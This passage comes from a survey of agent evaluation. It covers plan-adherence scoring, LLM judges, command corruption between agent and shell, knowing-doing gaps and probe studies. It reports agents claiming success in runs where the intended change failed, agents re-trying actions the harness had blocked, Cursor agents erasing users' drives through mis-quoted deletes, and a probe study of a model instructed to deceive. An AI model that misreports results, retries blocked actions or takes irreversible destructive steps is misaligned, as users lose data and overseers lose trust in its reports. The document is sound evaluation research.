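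DeepSeek had both problems on the household tasks. It solved 44.0 percent with no plan and 48.0 percent with a plan in view. Enforcing the type it had declared raised this to 72.1 percent, and using search for every task raised it to 91.8 percent. The types it chose also showed no sign of fitting the task. When the researchers randomly shuffled the declared types among the tasks, the expected success rate stayed about the same for all ten combinations of model and benchmark they tested.

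Forced dispatch evaluates the type of plan, not its content. For example, it can show that search would have worked better than a fixed list, but not that step 3 of the list was a mistake.

DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48.0 percent with an unenforced plan to 91.8 percent with the best type of enforced plan on the household tasks, and from 36.0 to 44.2 percent on SWE-bench. The best type on the household tasks was search, which gets about three attempts per task, so the researchers also gave the plain agent three attempts without a plan and had the same kind of judge pick one. DeepSeek then solved 52.6 percent, so extra attempts explain little of its gain. They explain more of the gain for Qwen, which solved 66.4 percent with three plain attempts and 79.6 percent with search. Search also requires an environment that can be reset, and an archive whose originals have been deleted cannot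 be.

The predefined type comes closest to testing plan-following alone, because the agent gets one attempt and has to follow a fixed list. Its gains are much less consistent. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48.0 to 55.6 percent on the household tasks and barely changed on SWE-bench (36.0 to 37.2 percent), but fell from 47.2 to 37.2 percent on WebArena. Gemma gained far more on the household tasks, rising from 15.3 to 51.5 percent. Enforcing the plan seems to help a weak agent that would otherwise stray from the task, and can hurt one that would have adapted sensibly. Most of DeepSeek's headline gain probably comes from better ways of organising the work.

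### Language models as judges

Rules like these need rewriting for each environment. A language model can instead read the run and score it. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose using several specialised judges for this. GPA stands for Goal-Plan-Action, and the idea is that failures arise where two or more of these don't match. *Plan quality* compares the plan with the goal, *plan adherence* compares the actions with the plan, and *goal fulfilment* compares the result with the goal. Other judges assess tool choice, tool use, logical consistency and efficiency.

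Experts had marked 281 errors in 59 recorded test runs of a research agent. The judges together found 95 percent of these errors, while a single general-purpose judge found about 54 percent.

The adherence judge's scores also matched human scores well. It grades each run from 0 to 3, and when the researchers merged the two middle grades, it agreed with a human scorer in 86.4 percent of runs. The figure for plan quality was 69.5 percent. The difference makes sense because the adherence judge can compare the actions with a written plan, while the quality judge has to decide what a good plan would have been.

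The results for individual errors are less reassuring. The adherence judge caught 89 percent of the errors that people had classed as departures from the plan, but only 52 percent of the errors it flagged belonged to that class. Jia and colleagues suggest that the experts' marks were incomplete, so some false alarms were real errors nobody had recorded. However, the accuracy they report for the judge fits a count in which all of its roughly 53 false alarms were among the 281 recorded errors, and people had assigned them to other classes. The judge seems better at detecting errors than at distinguishing departures from the plan from other errors, such as badly formed searches, and measuring gaps depends on that distinction.

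Experts identified 65 departures in the test runs, 52 of which were high-impact errors. They were looking for errors and had little reason to mark a harmless change of plan, so we can't conclude from these counts that most departures are serious.

Rating a plan's quality is also a poor substitute for trying the plan out. Oota and colleagues used a similar rubric on the household tasks and found almost no relation between a plan's score and whether the agent succeeded, with correlations of at most 0.18. Among DeepSeek's plans, the search plans received the lowest quality scores but had the highest success rate.

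### Justified changes of plan

In one household task, an agent had to put two pillows on a sofa. It planned to find a pillow, take it to the sofa, look for a second one and take that over too. It found both on the same armchair, so after delivering the first pillow it went straight back for the other. A scorer who required every planned step would mark the second search as missing, although the agent had no need to search again.

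Scoring strictly by order penalises this kind of adaptation because it treats the plan as correct whatever the agent learns later. Liu and colleagues found that compliance with the standard plan was generally higher in runs that fixed the bug, so following a good plan seems to help. But GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug and seemed to vary its approach with the difficulty of the problem. They also found that agents did worse with a poor plan than with none, and that adding sensible-looking phases early on could lower success. An agent may therefore be right to depart from such a plan.

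The versioned record described earlier avoids this by comparing each command with the plan in force at the time. Oota and colleagues instructed their judges to make the same comparison whenever the agent explicitly revised its plan. In the Goal-Plan-Action framework, the adherence judge also accepts replanned steps, and the quality judge assesses whether the new plan addresses whatever prompted the change.

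An agent could log a revision to its plan but give a poor reason for it. A scorer can accept the revision as justified if the observation the agent cites appears in the trajectory and bears on the step that changed, and if the new steps still follow the owner's rules.

*Drift* is then any departure from the plan in force that no accepted revision covers.

In the earlier example, the archive fills up after thirty of the forty files have been copied. The original plan contains 120 operations, since the agent has to copy, check and delete each file. A careful agent logs a revision, checks the thirty copies, deletes their originals and leaves the other ten files alone. It completes 90 of the planned operations, so its adherence to the original plan is 75 percent. A careless agent also copies and checks thirty files, but then deletes all forty originals without revising its plan. It completes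 100 operations, so its adherence is 83 percent.

The careless agent thus scores better for destroying ten files. The two runs have equal effect distances from the original plan, because each leaves ten files out of the archive. Scoring against the plan in force corrects the ranking. The careful agent completes all 90 operations of its revised plan, while the careless agent remains at 83 percent. Ten of the careless agent's deletions also break the rule against deleting a file without a matching copy. Those deletions need a separate count, because they are hard to see in an average over 120 operations.

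The scorer should also report the number of revisions, because a long series of small changes deserves a closer look even if each one has a plausible reason and meets the conditions.

Scorers can only partly check the agent's stated reasons. They can use the log to confirm that the archive was full when the agent said it was, but not that this is why the agent changed its plan.

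## Finding execution slips between the command and its effect

When a run departs from its plan, the command is a good place to start looking for the cause, because software can check a command more exactly than a belief or a motive. There are two kinds of execution slip. In an *agent-side slip*, the agent intends the right thing but writes the wrong command. In a *path-side slip*, the agent writes the right command, but something changes it before it reaches the program meant to run it.

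A programmer described an agent-side slip in a Hacker News thread that frontpage reproduces. Claude wrote that it would remove an unused function to clear a warning, but then deleted a whole source file. It noticed immediately and restored the file. The deletion was a valid command and ran as written, so the slip can be detected only by comparing the command with the stated plan.

In a path-side slip, the command matches the plan, but an error occurs between the command and its effect. Finding the slip requires knowing what text the program received, which ordinary logs don't record.

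### One command through five stages

Suppose an agent on Windows wants Python to print the text "2+2". It writes this command for PowerShell, a Windows shell (a program that reads typed commands and starts other programs):

`python -c 'print("2+2")'`

Yang and colleagues divide the path from there into five stages:

1. *Tool serialization.* The harness packs the command into a structured message and unpacks it again. The text is unchanged.
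2. *Host wrapper.* The harness starts PowerShell and hands it the text as a single argument, which also leaves it unchanged.
3. *Shell parse.* PowerShell splits the text into the program's name and two arguments, the second of which is `print("2+2")`.
4. *Process interface.* PowerShell 5.1, the version built into Windows, joins the arguments into one line, which Python has to split again. PowerShell doesn't protect the inner quotation marks, so Python's start-up code removes them as punctuation. The argument is now `print(2+2)`.
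5. *Target parser.* Python reads `print(2+2)` as a sum and prints 4.

No error appears. If the text had been "hi", Python would have received `print(hi)` and raised an unknown-name error, which the agent would have seen even though it never wrote that code.

Commands can change in four ways:

| Change | What the agent sends | What arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes consumed | `print("2+2")` | `print(2+2)` |
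| Text re-expanded | The literal text `%PATH%`, for a batch file | The computer's list of program folders |
| Text cut | A five-line script, through the older Windows shell cmd.exe | The first line |
| Arguments split or dropped | One file name, `old notes.txt` | Two names, `old` and `notes.txt` |

Git Bash, a Windows version of the shell common on Linux, also cuts a quoted argument after about 8,000 characters and merges pairs of backslashes into single ones. The merging can change what a program does, for example by making a script start a new line where it should write a backslash followed by the letter n.

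### Observing what arrived

Running a command again to see what a program received is unsafe if the command deletes files, and the second run may not match the first. Yang and colleagues instead keep the harness's normal way of starting the shell and replace only the program that would execute the command. The replacement, which they call a *witness*, reports the text it received and does nothing else. For Bash, the witness is a small file that the shell reads before it runs any command, and each observation takes about a tenth of a second.

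The next problem is deciding whether a difference in the text changes the action. In Bash, `"a\b"` and `"a\\b"` are different strings but produce the same word. The researchers therefore ran both versions through the receiving program's parser and compared the resulting actions. This method agreed with human annotators on all 115 pairs of sent and received texts. Plain string comparison wrongly reported a change in 15 of the 35 pairs where the action was the same.

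For a command that failed with an error, the method then separates agent-side from path-side slips. The shell parses the agent's original text without executing it. If the text doesn't parse, the agent wrote it badly. If it parses but the witness receives something different, the path changed it. In a third group, the text is valid and arrives intact but starts a second interpreter with its own rules, and the failure occurs there.

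This method doesn't detect every agent-side slip. If an agent issues a delete command instead of a move command, the command still parses, so the method would count it as correct. Finding such a slip requires the recorded plan.

To test whether a changed command caused a failure, Yang and colleagues used a *repair replay*. They wrote pairs of test tasks that differed in one piece of text, such as a file name, and looked for pairs in which the agent passed the harmless version and failed the hazardous one. They then replayed the agent's recorded actions unchanged in a fresh sandbox and repaired only the stage that the witness had identified, or both stages if a path changed commands at two. Of 173 failures with a changed command, 137 (79.2 percent) became passes. None of the 187 failures without a changed command did, which is good evidence that the repair fixed damaged commands and didn't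 just make the tasks easier.

Damage at one stage can also hide damage at the next. On a path with two faulty stages, repairing both fixed 69 failures. Repairing only the first fixed 31 of these, and repairing only the second fixed none. An investigator who repaired only one stage and saw no improvement could wrongly conclude that the stage had not been faulty.

Rerunning developers' real commands would have been unsafe, so the replays used test tasks. The figures for real use therefore depend on the witness and the parsers, with human labels as a check on a sample.

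### How many commands change

The main corpus contains 47,828 shell commands that two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, ran on Windows in 261 sessions. The sessions came from six developers at one company over 11 weeks.

The study's best-known figure is that Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0 percent of "exposed" calls. A call is *exposed* if its text contains something the path might damage, which for Bash means a pair of backslashes, a heredoc (a block of text embedded in the command, often a short program) or at least 1,000 characters. The researchers selected these calls by their text before testing them. The tool changed 902 of the 7,491 exposed Bash calls and none of the others, so the rate among all 32,259 Bash calls was about 2.8 percent. Including PowerShell, the path changed 1,199 calls, or 2.5 percent of the corpus.

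That rate is still high for anyone who runs agents for hours, because 23 of the 27 sessions with at least 100 Bash calls contained at least one changed call. The true rate is somewhat higher, because the researchers replayed every call through the shortest wrapper the harness uses, and longer wrappers cut off more text.

Most of the changes gave the agent no warning. Before the researchers installed a fix, the tool merged backslash pairs in 663 calls, and in 535 of these (80.7 percent) the altered command ran without a reported error. The replay also found 11 calls that were cut short, all of which had failed with an error. The study doesn't report how many of the altered commands did harm.

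I do not expect the 12.0 percent to hold elsewhere. Two developers from outside the company contributed Windows sessions as a further test, and only 7 of their 657 exposed calls changed, about 1 percent. The difference may come from the kind of code people write, since a backslash pair is the main risk.

On Linux, by contrast, every command arrived as written when a harness passed it to Bash as an argument, including 161,214 Codex calls from the outside developers. Commands did change when the harness processed them first. For example, Terminus-2 types commands into an interactive shell, where a tab triggers automatic completion and an exclamation mark can bring back earlier commands. Of the 245 publicly recorded keystroke batches that contained either hazard, 186 changed. The operating system therefore matters less than how the harness starts the shell, although the most common ways of starting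 it are much safer on Linux.

### Why the model gets the blame

In the main corpus, 426 calls failed with a Bash or Python parse error. The method attributed 306 of these to the path, 84 to the agent and 36 to a second interpreter. In all 306 path cases, the error message described the problem as a fault in the agent's own text.

Language models that judge failures from the trajectory receive the same message. Yang and colleagues tested three published judging methods on 102 failures for which two annotators agreed on the cause. The annotators attributed 56 of the failures to the path. A judge that read the whole log at once attributed none to the path and 97 to the model, which is the 95.1 percent mentioned earlier.

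The other two judges blamed the path more often but could hardly tell when it was at fault. One blamed it in 29 of the 56 path-side failures and in 20 of the other 46. The witness method correctly attributed 54 of the 56 to the path and wrongly attributed one other failure to it.

All three judges ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, so the 95.1 percent is weak evidence of how a current model would do. A stronger judge might flag the path more often, but it would still have to guess what arrived. The researchers also sampled separately from each category their method had assigned, so "more than half" describes the sample and is not an estimate for all failures.

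Agents have the same difficulty as the judges. In one test, 13 models had to save their work with a message that contained quotation marks. All 13 wrote correct commands, but the commands were damaged before they took effect, and the intended message was saved in only 1 of 39 runs. In 19 runs, the agent reported success anyway.

The path a call takes to a tool can change which model looks better. On 135 chains of dependent calls, Qwen2.5-72B answered 29 more correctly than Hermes-3, another open model, when calls went straight to the tools. Through two PowerShell paths, Qwen answered two and three fewer correctly than Hermes-3. After the researchers repaired those paths, Qwen led again, by five and four. A fair comparison of how well two models carry out their plans therefore requires running both through the same harness, started the same way, and checking that path for damage.

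### What the harness sends back

Even when a command arrives intact, the harness can cause errors by altering the result it returns to the agent. It might shorten an error message, or block a risky action and report only that it did so. The agent then plans its next step from the altered result, so what looks like the agent's slip may be a mistake the harness caused.

Yi and Song (2027), in *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents*, kept the model and the task fixed and varied the harness. One of their six harnesses showed the model everything, one blocked risky actions and another left out resource-intensive checks. For each harness, they gave the model the record it would have seen and asked it to forecast, several steps ahead, how far the task would get, what might fail and what it would do next. No commands ran during these forecasts.

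On eight coding tasks, the forecasts under the other five harnesses differed from those under the fully visible one by 0.39 to 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of this difference comes from how it is measured. One component compares the first eight tokens of the recommended action, so two ways of wording the same action count as completely different. This component and another that compares lists of constraints were at or near their maximum almost everywhere. Together they make up 30 percent of the weight, so they add about 0.30 to every score. The remaining components, which cover progress, risk and likely failures, differed by only 0.13 to 0.26.

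A better test sorted the recommended actions into six broad types. The model recommended different types of action 28.0 percent of the time in the quarter of comparisons where the forecasts of progress, risk and failure were most alike, and 59.5 percent of the time in the quarter where they were least alike. This suggests that what a harness shows an agent affects what the agent does next, though ambiguous tasks could make both the forecasts and the actions differ. Yi and Song report no comparison of repeated runs under the same harness, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

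They also found that in 42 of 60 cases where the harness blocked a risky action, the model proposed the same kind of action again within three steps. A scorer who looked only at executed actions would miss these attempts, so a record should include the raw result, the version the agent saw and any commands the harness blocked.

### The emptied drive of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, an agent in Cursor, a code editor, was converting spreadsheets on a user's Windows computer. When it had finished, it tried to delete one temporary folder. The user's bug report, *[Windows] Agent Shell* (2026), includes the logged command, here with the path shortened:

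`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"d:\...\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\""`

The command asks cmd.exe to remove the folder with everything in it (`/s`) and without asking for confirmation (`/q`). The user reconstructed what happened from Cursor's logs and from the journal in which Windows records changes to files:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:58:11 | The delete command starts. |
| 13:58:23 | Cursor logs that a folder it was watching has disappeared. |
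| 13:58:52 | The command ends with error code 32 and the marker "TMP_STILL_EXISTS". |
| 13:58:55 | The agent finishes its job. |

In those 40 seconds, Windows recorded about 210,000 deletions across the D: drive. Files that other programs had open survived. The temporary folder also survived, probably because the shell was running inside it and Windows doesn't delete a folder in use. Error code 32 means that a file or folder is in use, and according to the user, the agent concluded that a routine cleanup had failed. But the error output also listed paths unrelated to a temporary folder, such as `\System Volume Information`.

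The quotation marks caused the problem. In a similar case, Notebookcheck explains that many languages treat a quotation mark after a backslash as part of the text, but PowerShell uses a different character for this. PowerShell therefore ends the quoted text too early, leaving `rmdir /s /q \`, where the lone backslash means the root of the current drive. The user instead blamed the backslash before the closing quotation mark. Notebookcheck's explanation fits the error output slightly better, because the paths in it start at the root. Cursor's staff confirmed that this kind of quoting can redirect the deletion to the root of the drive, and said they already knew of the pattern.

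They knew because it had happened before, on 15 June, when a Cursor agent moved a project off a user's desktop and then tried to delete the empty folder with the same form of command. The user lost about 200 GB and had to reinstall Windows. *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive* (2026) is especially useful because the user recovered the agent's own texts from a backup. The agent had labelled the command "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd", which gives a stated plan to compare with the result. In its next piece of reasoning, the agent recognised that a quoting problem had deleted the root of the drive. The July agent apparently did not notice its slip, though in both cases it was already too late to save the files.

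In a third case, *Agent wiped D* (2026), the first attempt to delete some files failed because a program was still using them. The agent tried again with a more forceful command and erased about 80 GB. A Codex user reported a similar loss in *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, but offered faulty quoting only as the most plausible explanation.

These slips are hard to classify as agent-side or path-side because none of the reports includes the tool's description. Yang and colleagues judge a command by the shell that the description specifies. If Cursor's description specified PowerShell, the agent used the wrong kind of quoting and the slip was agent-side. If it specified a different shell, the slip was path-side. An investigator would therefore need the description as well as the command and the received text. Cursor's staff treated the problem as a bug in their product,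 which seems right in either case because the software let an unchecked command erase a drive.

### Checking the state before and after a step

The agents in June and July checked their work. The July run printed a marker to show whether the temporary folder still existed, and the June command ended with a line of Python that tested the same thing for the desktop folder. Both checks covered only the folder the agent meant to delete, so the June check could have reported complete success even if the rest of the drive had been deleted. Effect distance, which counts every item that changed, would have been close to 1 for the July run.

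Listing the top level of the drive before and after the command would have exposed the damage immediately, but it would not have saved the files, because a single command did all the harm. To prevent the loss, the harness needed to check before running the deletion. For example, it could have used a crude version of the witness, sending a harmless listing command through the same shells with the same quoting. That command would probably have returned the contents of the whole drive instead of a few temporary files, and the harness could then have refused to run the deletion.

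A check after the step is enough when the damage comes from a later command. In the Gemini CLI case from the AI Incident Database, the agent failed to create a folder and then tried to move files into it. When the destination folder doesn't exist, Windows can treat the folder's name as a new name for the file, so each file replaces the one before. The agent later guessed that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently". Listing the parent folder before the first move would have caught the problem whether or not there was an error message.

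In the archive example, the agent can check the copies after making them, because the originals still exist. Before deleting anything, it needs to see exactly which files the deleting program will receive.

A rehearsal has to take the same route as the real command to reproduce the damage, but a check of the result should take a different route, because a damaged path could also corrupt the check. Yang and colleagues found a related problem with an earlier replay method from *QuoteBench*, which bypasses the host wrapper but otherwise uses the normal path. It detected only 51 of the 137 failures that their own replay had traced to the path, and none of the 48 in which the process interface was the only faulty stage.

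The harness should probably run these checks instead of leaving them to the agent. When Yang and colleagues showed two Qwen2.5 models both the command they had sent and the version that arrived, the models did not do significantly better. Newer models might, but the July agent also had the evidence in its error output and apparently misread it. A harness can instead deliver the command in a form that the faulty stage doesn't parse, such as a file, or refuse to run it. The researchers' fix for Claude Code takes the first approach and adds about 4 milliseconds per call.

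Asking the user to approve each command is less reliable. In the June discussion, another user pointed out that people prompted for every harmless command soon approve every command by reflex, and Cursor's staff agreed. The July user later installed a filter that blocks deletion if the target is the root of a drive, if the shell is running inside the target or if a backslash comes before the closing quotation mark. All other deletions need approval. The filter would have stopped the July command, but by default Cursor runs the command anyway if the filter crashes.

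## Telling a misread situation from a failure to act on a correct reading

A run can end badly even if every command arrives intact and does what the agent meant. Suppose the archive job loses ten files this way. The agent may have wrongly believed that all forty copies were complete, or it may have correctly noted that ten were missing and deleted all forty originals anyway. The first case is a mistake in Reason's sense. The second resembles the poker agents that stated sound odds and then misapplied the betting rule. Better checking would help only in the first case, because in the second the agent had already found that copies were missing.

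Researchers call a failure to act on a correct reading the *knowing-doing gap*. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measured it in a bandit task, where a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The open model Gemma2 27B had to calculate a score for each option and then choose one. A program could check the two steps separately, because a formula gives both the right scores and the right choice.

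### A reference player with the same information

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) cites earlier work in which 87 percent of the models' rationales were correct, but the models still tended to pick a familiar option over the better one they had just derived. Most jobs have no formula for the best choice, so testers compare the agent's result with that of a reference player. In RetailBench, a simulated supermarket, the reference player reads facts from the simulator that the agent never sees.

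Comparing an agent with an all-seeing player can't show why the agent did worse. Suppose the agent spends $9,000 on a job and the all-seeing player spends $5,000. The $4,000 difference includes losses that nobody with the agent's information could have avoided, losses from misreading the evidence, and losses from acting badly on a correct reading. If a *fair* reference player, who sees only what the agent sees, spends $7,000, then $2,000 of the difference came from the missing information.

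The other $2,000 still combines losses from misreading and from failure to act, because the fair player may also read the evidence better than the agent. Deb and Krishnan go too far in attributing the shortfall against their fair player entirely to failure to act. To separate the two causes, they also need their second measurement, a record of what the agent believed each week.

### Twenty-six weeks of stock ordering

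In STOCKTAKE, the agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks and tries to keep the total cost down. Sea freight costs about $4 per unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and takes one, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. Six hidden factors drive the costs: demand, the supplier's health, freight rates, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal.

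The agent sees only symptoms of these hidden factors, and some symptoms are misleading. The supplier's scorecard is always one grade too high, and a false alarm at the canal looks the same as the first week of a real closure. The agent's orders never affect the hidden factors, so every player can face the same sequence of events.

The fair reference player keeps a probability for each possible state of each factor and updates it every week by Bayes' rule. It then simulates about 200 possible futures, prices a short menu of actions against them and takes the cheapest. At the other extreme, a simple rule tops up the stock to a fixed level and ignores all symptoms. The agent's score places it between the two:

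$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{simple rule}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{simple rule}} - C_{\text{reference}}}$$

In one sequence, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference player $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude's skill was therefore 562/2,169, or 0.26.

The agent must write a rationale for each order it places. Another model, GPT-5 mini, reads each rationale without seeing the true state and lists the factors the agent describes as current problems. Deb and Krishnan compare this list with the factors that were actually under stress. When a second model did the same job, its list matched GPT-5 mini's exactly in only 43 percent of sampled weeks, but the two models agreed 89 percent of the time on which truly stressed factors the agent had named.

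Four models each played fifty sequences, with 283 periods of stress in total.

| Model | Stress periods named | Mean delay (weeks) | Mean skill | Stockouts, stress named | Stockouts, stress not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

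The last two columns give the share of stressed weeks in which the importer ran short of stock. All four models named the problems about equally well, but Grok and DeepSeek spent more on average than a rule that ignores the symptoms.

Deb and Krishnan don't divide the failures between misreading and failing to act, but their counts allow a rough division for stockouts. In about 84 to 89 percent of the stressed weeks that ended in a stockout, depending on the model, the agent had named a real problem. That share overstates the role of inaction, because agents named a problem in 69 to 80 percent of all stressed weeks, and the weeks when they did were probably the worst. A stockout may also result from an order placed weeks earlier.

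Stockout counts also don't capture the opposite failure, paying too much for protection. In one sequence, DeepSeek correctly diagnosed a two-week canal closure. It then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered 80 units, although demand was about 20 a week and 117 units were already on their way. Its skill in that sequence was −1.45. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87 percent of the sequences with a price spike, it never fixed its freight rate. But it had the best overall score, so some of this restraint may have been sensible.

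Deb and Krishnan point out two limits of the method. The reference player knows the true probabilities behind the simulation, while the agent gets only a verbal description, so this difference may explain some of the agent's shortfall. An agent may also track a problem without writing about it, so its stated beliefs are a lower bound on what it has detected.

Stated belief can also make an agent look better informed than it is, because none of these measures counts false alarms. An agent that complained about the port every week would "detect" every port problem immediately. Grok and DeepSeek had the shortest delays and the worst scores, a pattern that frequent false alarms might produce. Deb and Krishnan checked the nine sequences in which Claude did worse than the simple rule, and found that about nine in ten of its air orders in those sequences coincided with a real disruption. They report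 no such check for Grok or DeepSeek.

Naming a problem is also weak evidence of understanding it. Claude named the port congestion in one sequence but ordered nothing in week 22, with empty shelves, because it counted 104 units in transit as four to five weeks of cover. Those units were still delayed at the port. Deb and Krishnan treat this as a failure to act on a correct diagnosis, but Claude may have misjudged when the units would arrive, which would be a wrong belief. A record of the effects Claude expected, such as "60 units will arrive in week 23", would help tell the two apart.

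I think the evidence for a knowing-doing gap in STOCKTAKE is fairly strong for Claude and weaker for the two models with negative scores. Each model played each sequence only once, but the differences in skill are large.

### Knowing and acting in a two-by-two table

A simpler way to separate the two is to ask the agent what a task requires and, in a separate run, watch what it does. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) did this with 18 models and 1,076 tasks in *From Knowing to Acting*. In one run, the model could only list the tools it would need, not carry out the task. In the other, it worked freely. Comparing each run with the correct list of tools gives four possible outcomes.

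These are the results for two versions of the open model Qwen3-235B on tasks that require external tools. The plain version answers directly, while the reasoning version writes out its reasoning first.

| | Acted correctly | Acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Knew which tools it needed** | plain 53.23%, reasoning 92.16% | plain 43.87%, reasoning 4.31% |
| **Did not know** | plain 1.29%, reasoning 2.35% | plain 1.61%, reasoning 1.18% |

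The *directional gap* is the share of tasks where the model identified the tools it needed but acted wrongly, minus the share where it did not identify them but acted correctly. The gap is +42.58 percentage points (43.87 − 1.29) for the plain version and +1.96 for the reasoning version. Both versions almost always identified the tools they needed, so the reasoning version's improvement came from acting on that information.

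That result doesn't hold for tasks that needed no tools. On those, the gap went from −37.18 to +6.28, because the reasoning version was better at recognising that no tool was needed but often called one anyway. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, had a gap of +44.51 on the tasks that did require tools, larger than the plain Qwen model's.

A gap near zero can also hide a bad result. On tasks that needed tools for only some of their parts, GPT-4o had a gap of zero because the two kinds of mismatch each occurred in 4.89 percent of tasks, but it was wrong on both counts in 89.40 percent. It is therefore better to report all four cells than the gap alone.

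Whether a model counts as having acted wrongly depends on the list of required tools, which is the same for every model. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, point out that a weak model may need a calculator for a sum that a strong one can do unaided. When they defined need by each model's own performance, tool use still didn't match need in 26.5 to 54.0 percent of arithmetic cases and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of factual ones. So a fixed list can't be the whole explanation for such mismatches.

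### Estimating the gap from beliefs and values

Asking the agent about its beliefs may prompt it to work out something it had not considered. Okcu and colleagues therefore also estimated beliefs from the model's internal activity in their grid world. They trained *probes*, small programs that predict a fact from the numbers inside a model, to read the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. This gave a probability for each possible state, which they combined with the values they had inferred from the agent's moves.

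Let *q* be the estimated belief about the state *s*, and let *V(s, a)* be the inferred value of the state that action *a* leads to. If the agent chooses *a*, the belief-action gap is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[V(s,a')] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[V(s,a)]$$

This is the value the agent gives up by not taking the best action under its own belief. A second quantity measures how much it would gain by learning the true state before choosing:

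$$I = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[\max_{a'} V(s,a')\big] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[V(s,a')]$$

In a constructed example, an agent is unsure where it is and moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. Moving up would have had an expected value of 3.95, and an agent that knew its position could have expected 5.34. So *R*, the value lost by moving right instead of up, is 1.48, and *I*, the value lost by not knowing its position, is 1.39.

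However, neither quantity detects a confident mistake. The agent that trusted the false note about the archive was sure of its belief and acted on it, so both *R* and *I* would be about zero. Finding that error requires comparing the belief with the true state.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average *R* was 0.47 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.27 after it reasoned. *I* rose from 0.21 to 0.31. Reasoning seems to have brought the moves closer to the estimated beliefs, even though those beliefs became less precise. The probe found the agent's exact position 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent after.

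These averages are rough. The inferred values predicted fewer than half of the agent's moves, so a sensible move could look inconsistent because the values were wrong. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, which could account for some of the change. The whole grid was visible in the prompt, so an imprecise probe reading of the agent's position doesn't mean the model lacked that information.

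Direct questions about the model's surroundings gave clearer evidence. In the decisions Okcu and colleagues examined, the model's preferred move changed 682 times while it reasoned, but its answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers remained correct, so something other than a misreading of those six facts must have made the move worse.

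To find out what did influence the move, the researchers gave the model the prompt from one decision (A) with part of the reasoning from another (B), where the agent had moved differently, and made it choose immediately. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave B's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of B's reasoning they included, and A's move only 0.13 to 0.17. The model could still see A's grid, but B's reasoning mostly outweighed it.

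Editing the internal activity had much less effect. Pushing it towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing the activity over the last twelve tokens of reasoning with activity from another decision produced the other decision's move in at most 20.8 percent of cases. Okcu and colleagues caution that the model may still have used the information, since other edits might have worked.

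### Games against an opponent with a hidden strategy

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) estimates how many points models lose because of the gap. In one of its games, two players repeatedly choose A or B, and a table in the prompt gives the points for each combination. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer from earlier rounds. The researchers used a probe to read three open models' estimates of this probability, then worked out which choice would earn the most points if that estimate were right.

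That choice had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it achieved 96.2 percent of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent. Part of the problem was a bias towards the letter A. Llama often gave the best choice a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but much less when it was labelled B.

The 95 percent figure includes even tiny gains, and a model that splits its probability between A and B will nearly always do slightly worse than the best single choice. But the conclusion held when Sobotka and colleagues replaced each model's mixture with its most likely choice. A more serious limitation is that the models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the result applies to snap decisions.

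The opponent's strategy is also easy to estimate by counting its past moves, and a simple predictor trained on the visible history did almost as well as the probe. The payoff result therefore shows that the models failed to use helpful evidence, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they had already formed a belief from it. The probe did much better than the simple predictor on harder targets, such as which of two types the opponent was.

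The comparison also worked without a probe, using the belief the model stated when asked. Acting on that belief would have raised GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in only 8.5 percent of games with two possible actions, but in 28.1 percent of games with three. Newer models may have largely closed the gap between belief and action in the simplest games, but it can return when the choice gets slightly harder.

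### Whether the model can use what a probe reads

Sobotka and colleagues argue for something close to the claim that a model knew the right answer if a probe can read that answer inside it, even when the model acts wrongly. Their probes are linear, meaning they only compute weighted sums of the model's internal numbers. Each component of the model also begins by taking weighted sums of those numbers, so anything a linear probe can read is available to the next component. They also found that the information remained readable in the late layers, where the model forms its action.

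I think this shows only that a model with suitable weights could use the information. The researchers train a probe on examples labelled with the right answer, so it can learn to extract information that this model's own components may never have learned to extract. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) likewise distinguishes information that a system represents from information that its later computations use. It recommends testing for use by removing or changing the information and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected.

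Such tests often find a difference. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B when the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Removing internal features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed 13 to 27 percent of answers. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent. In five repeats, the contrast was smaller, at about 11 percent against 6 percent.

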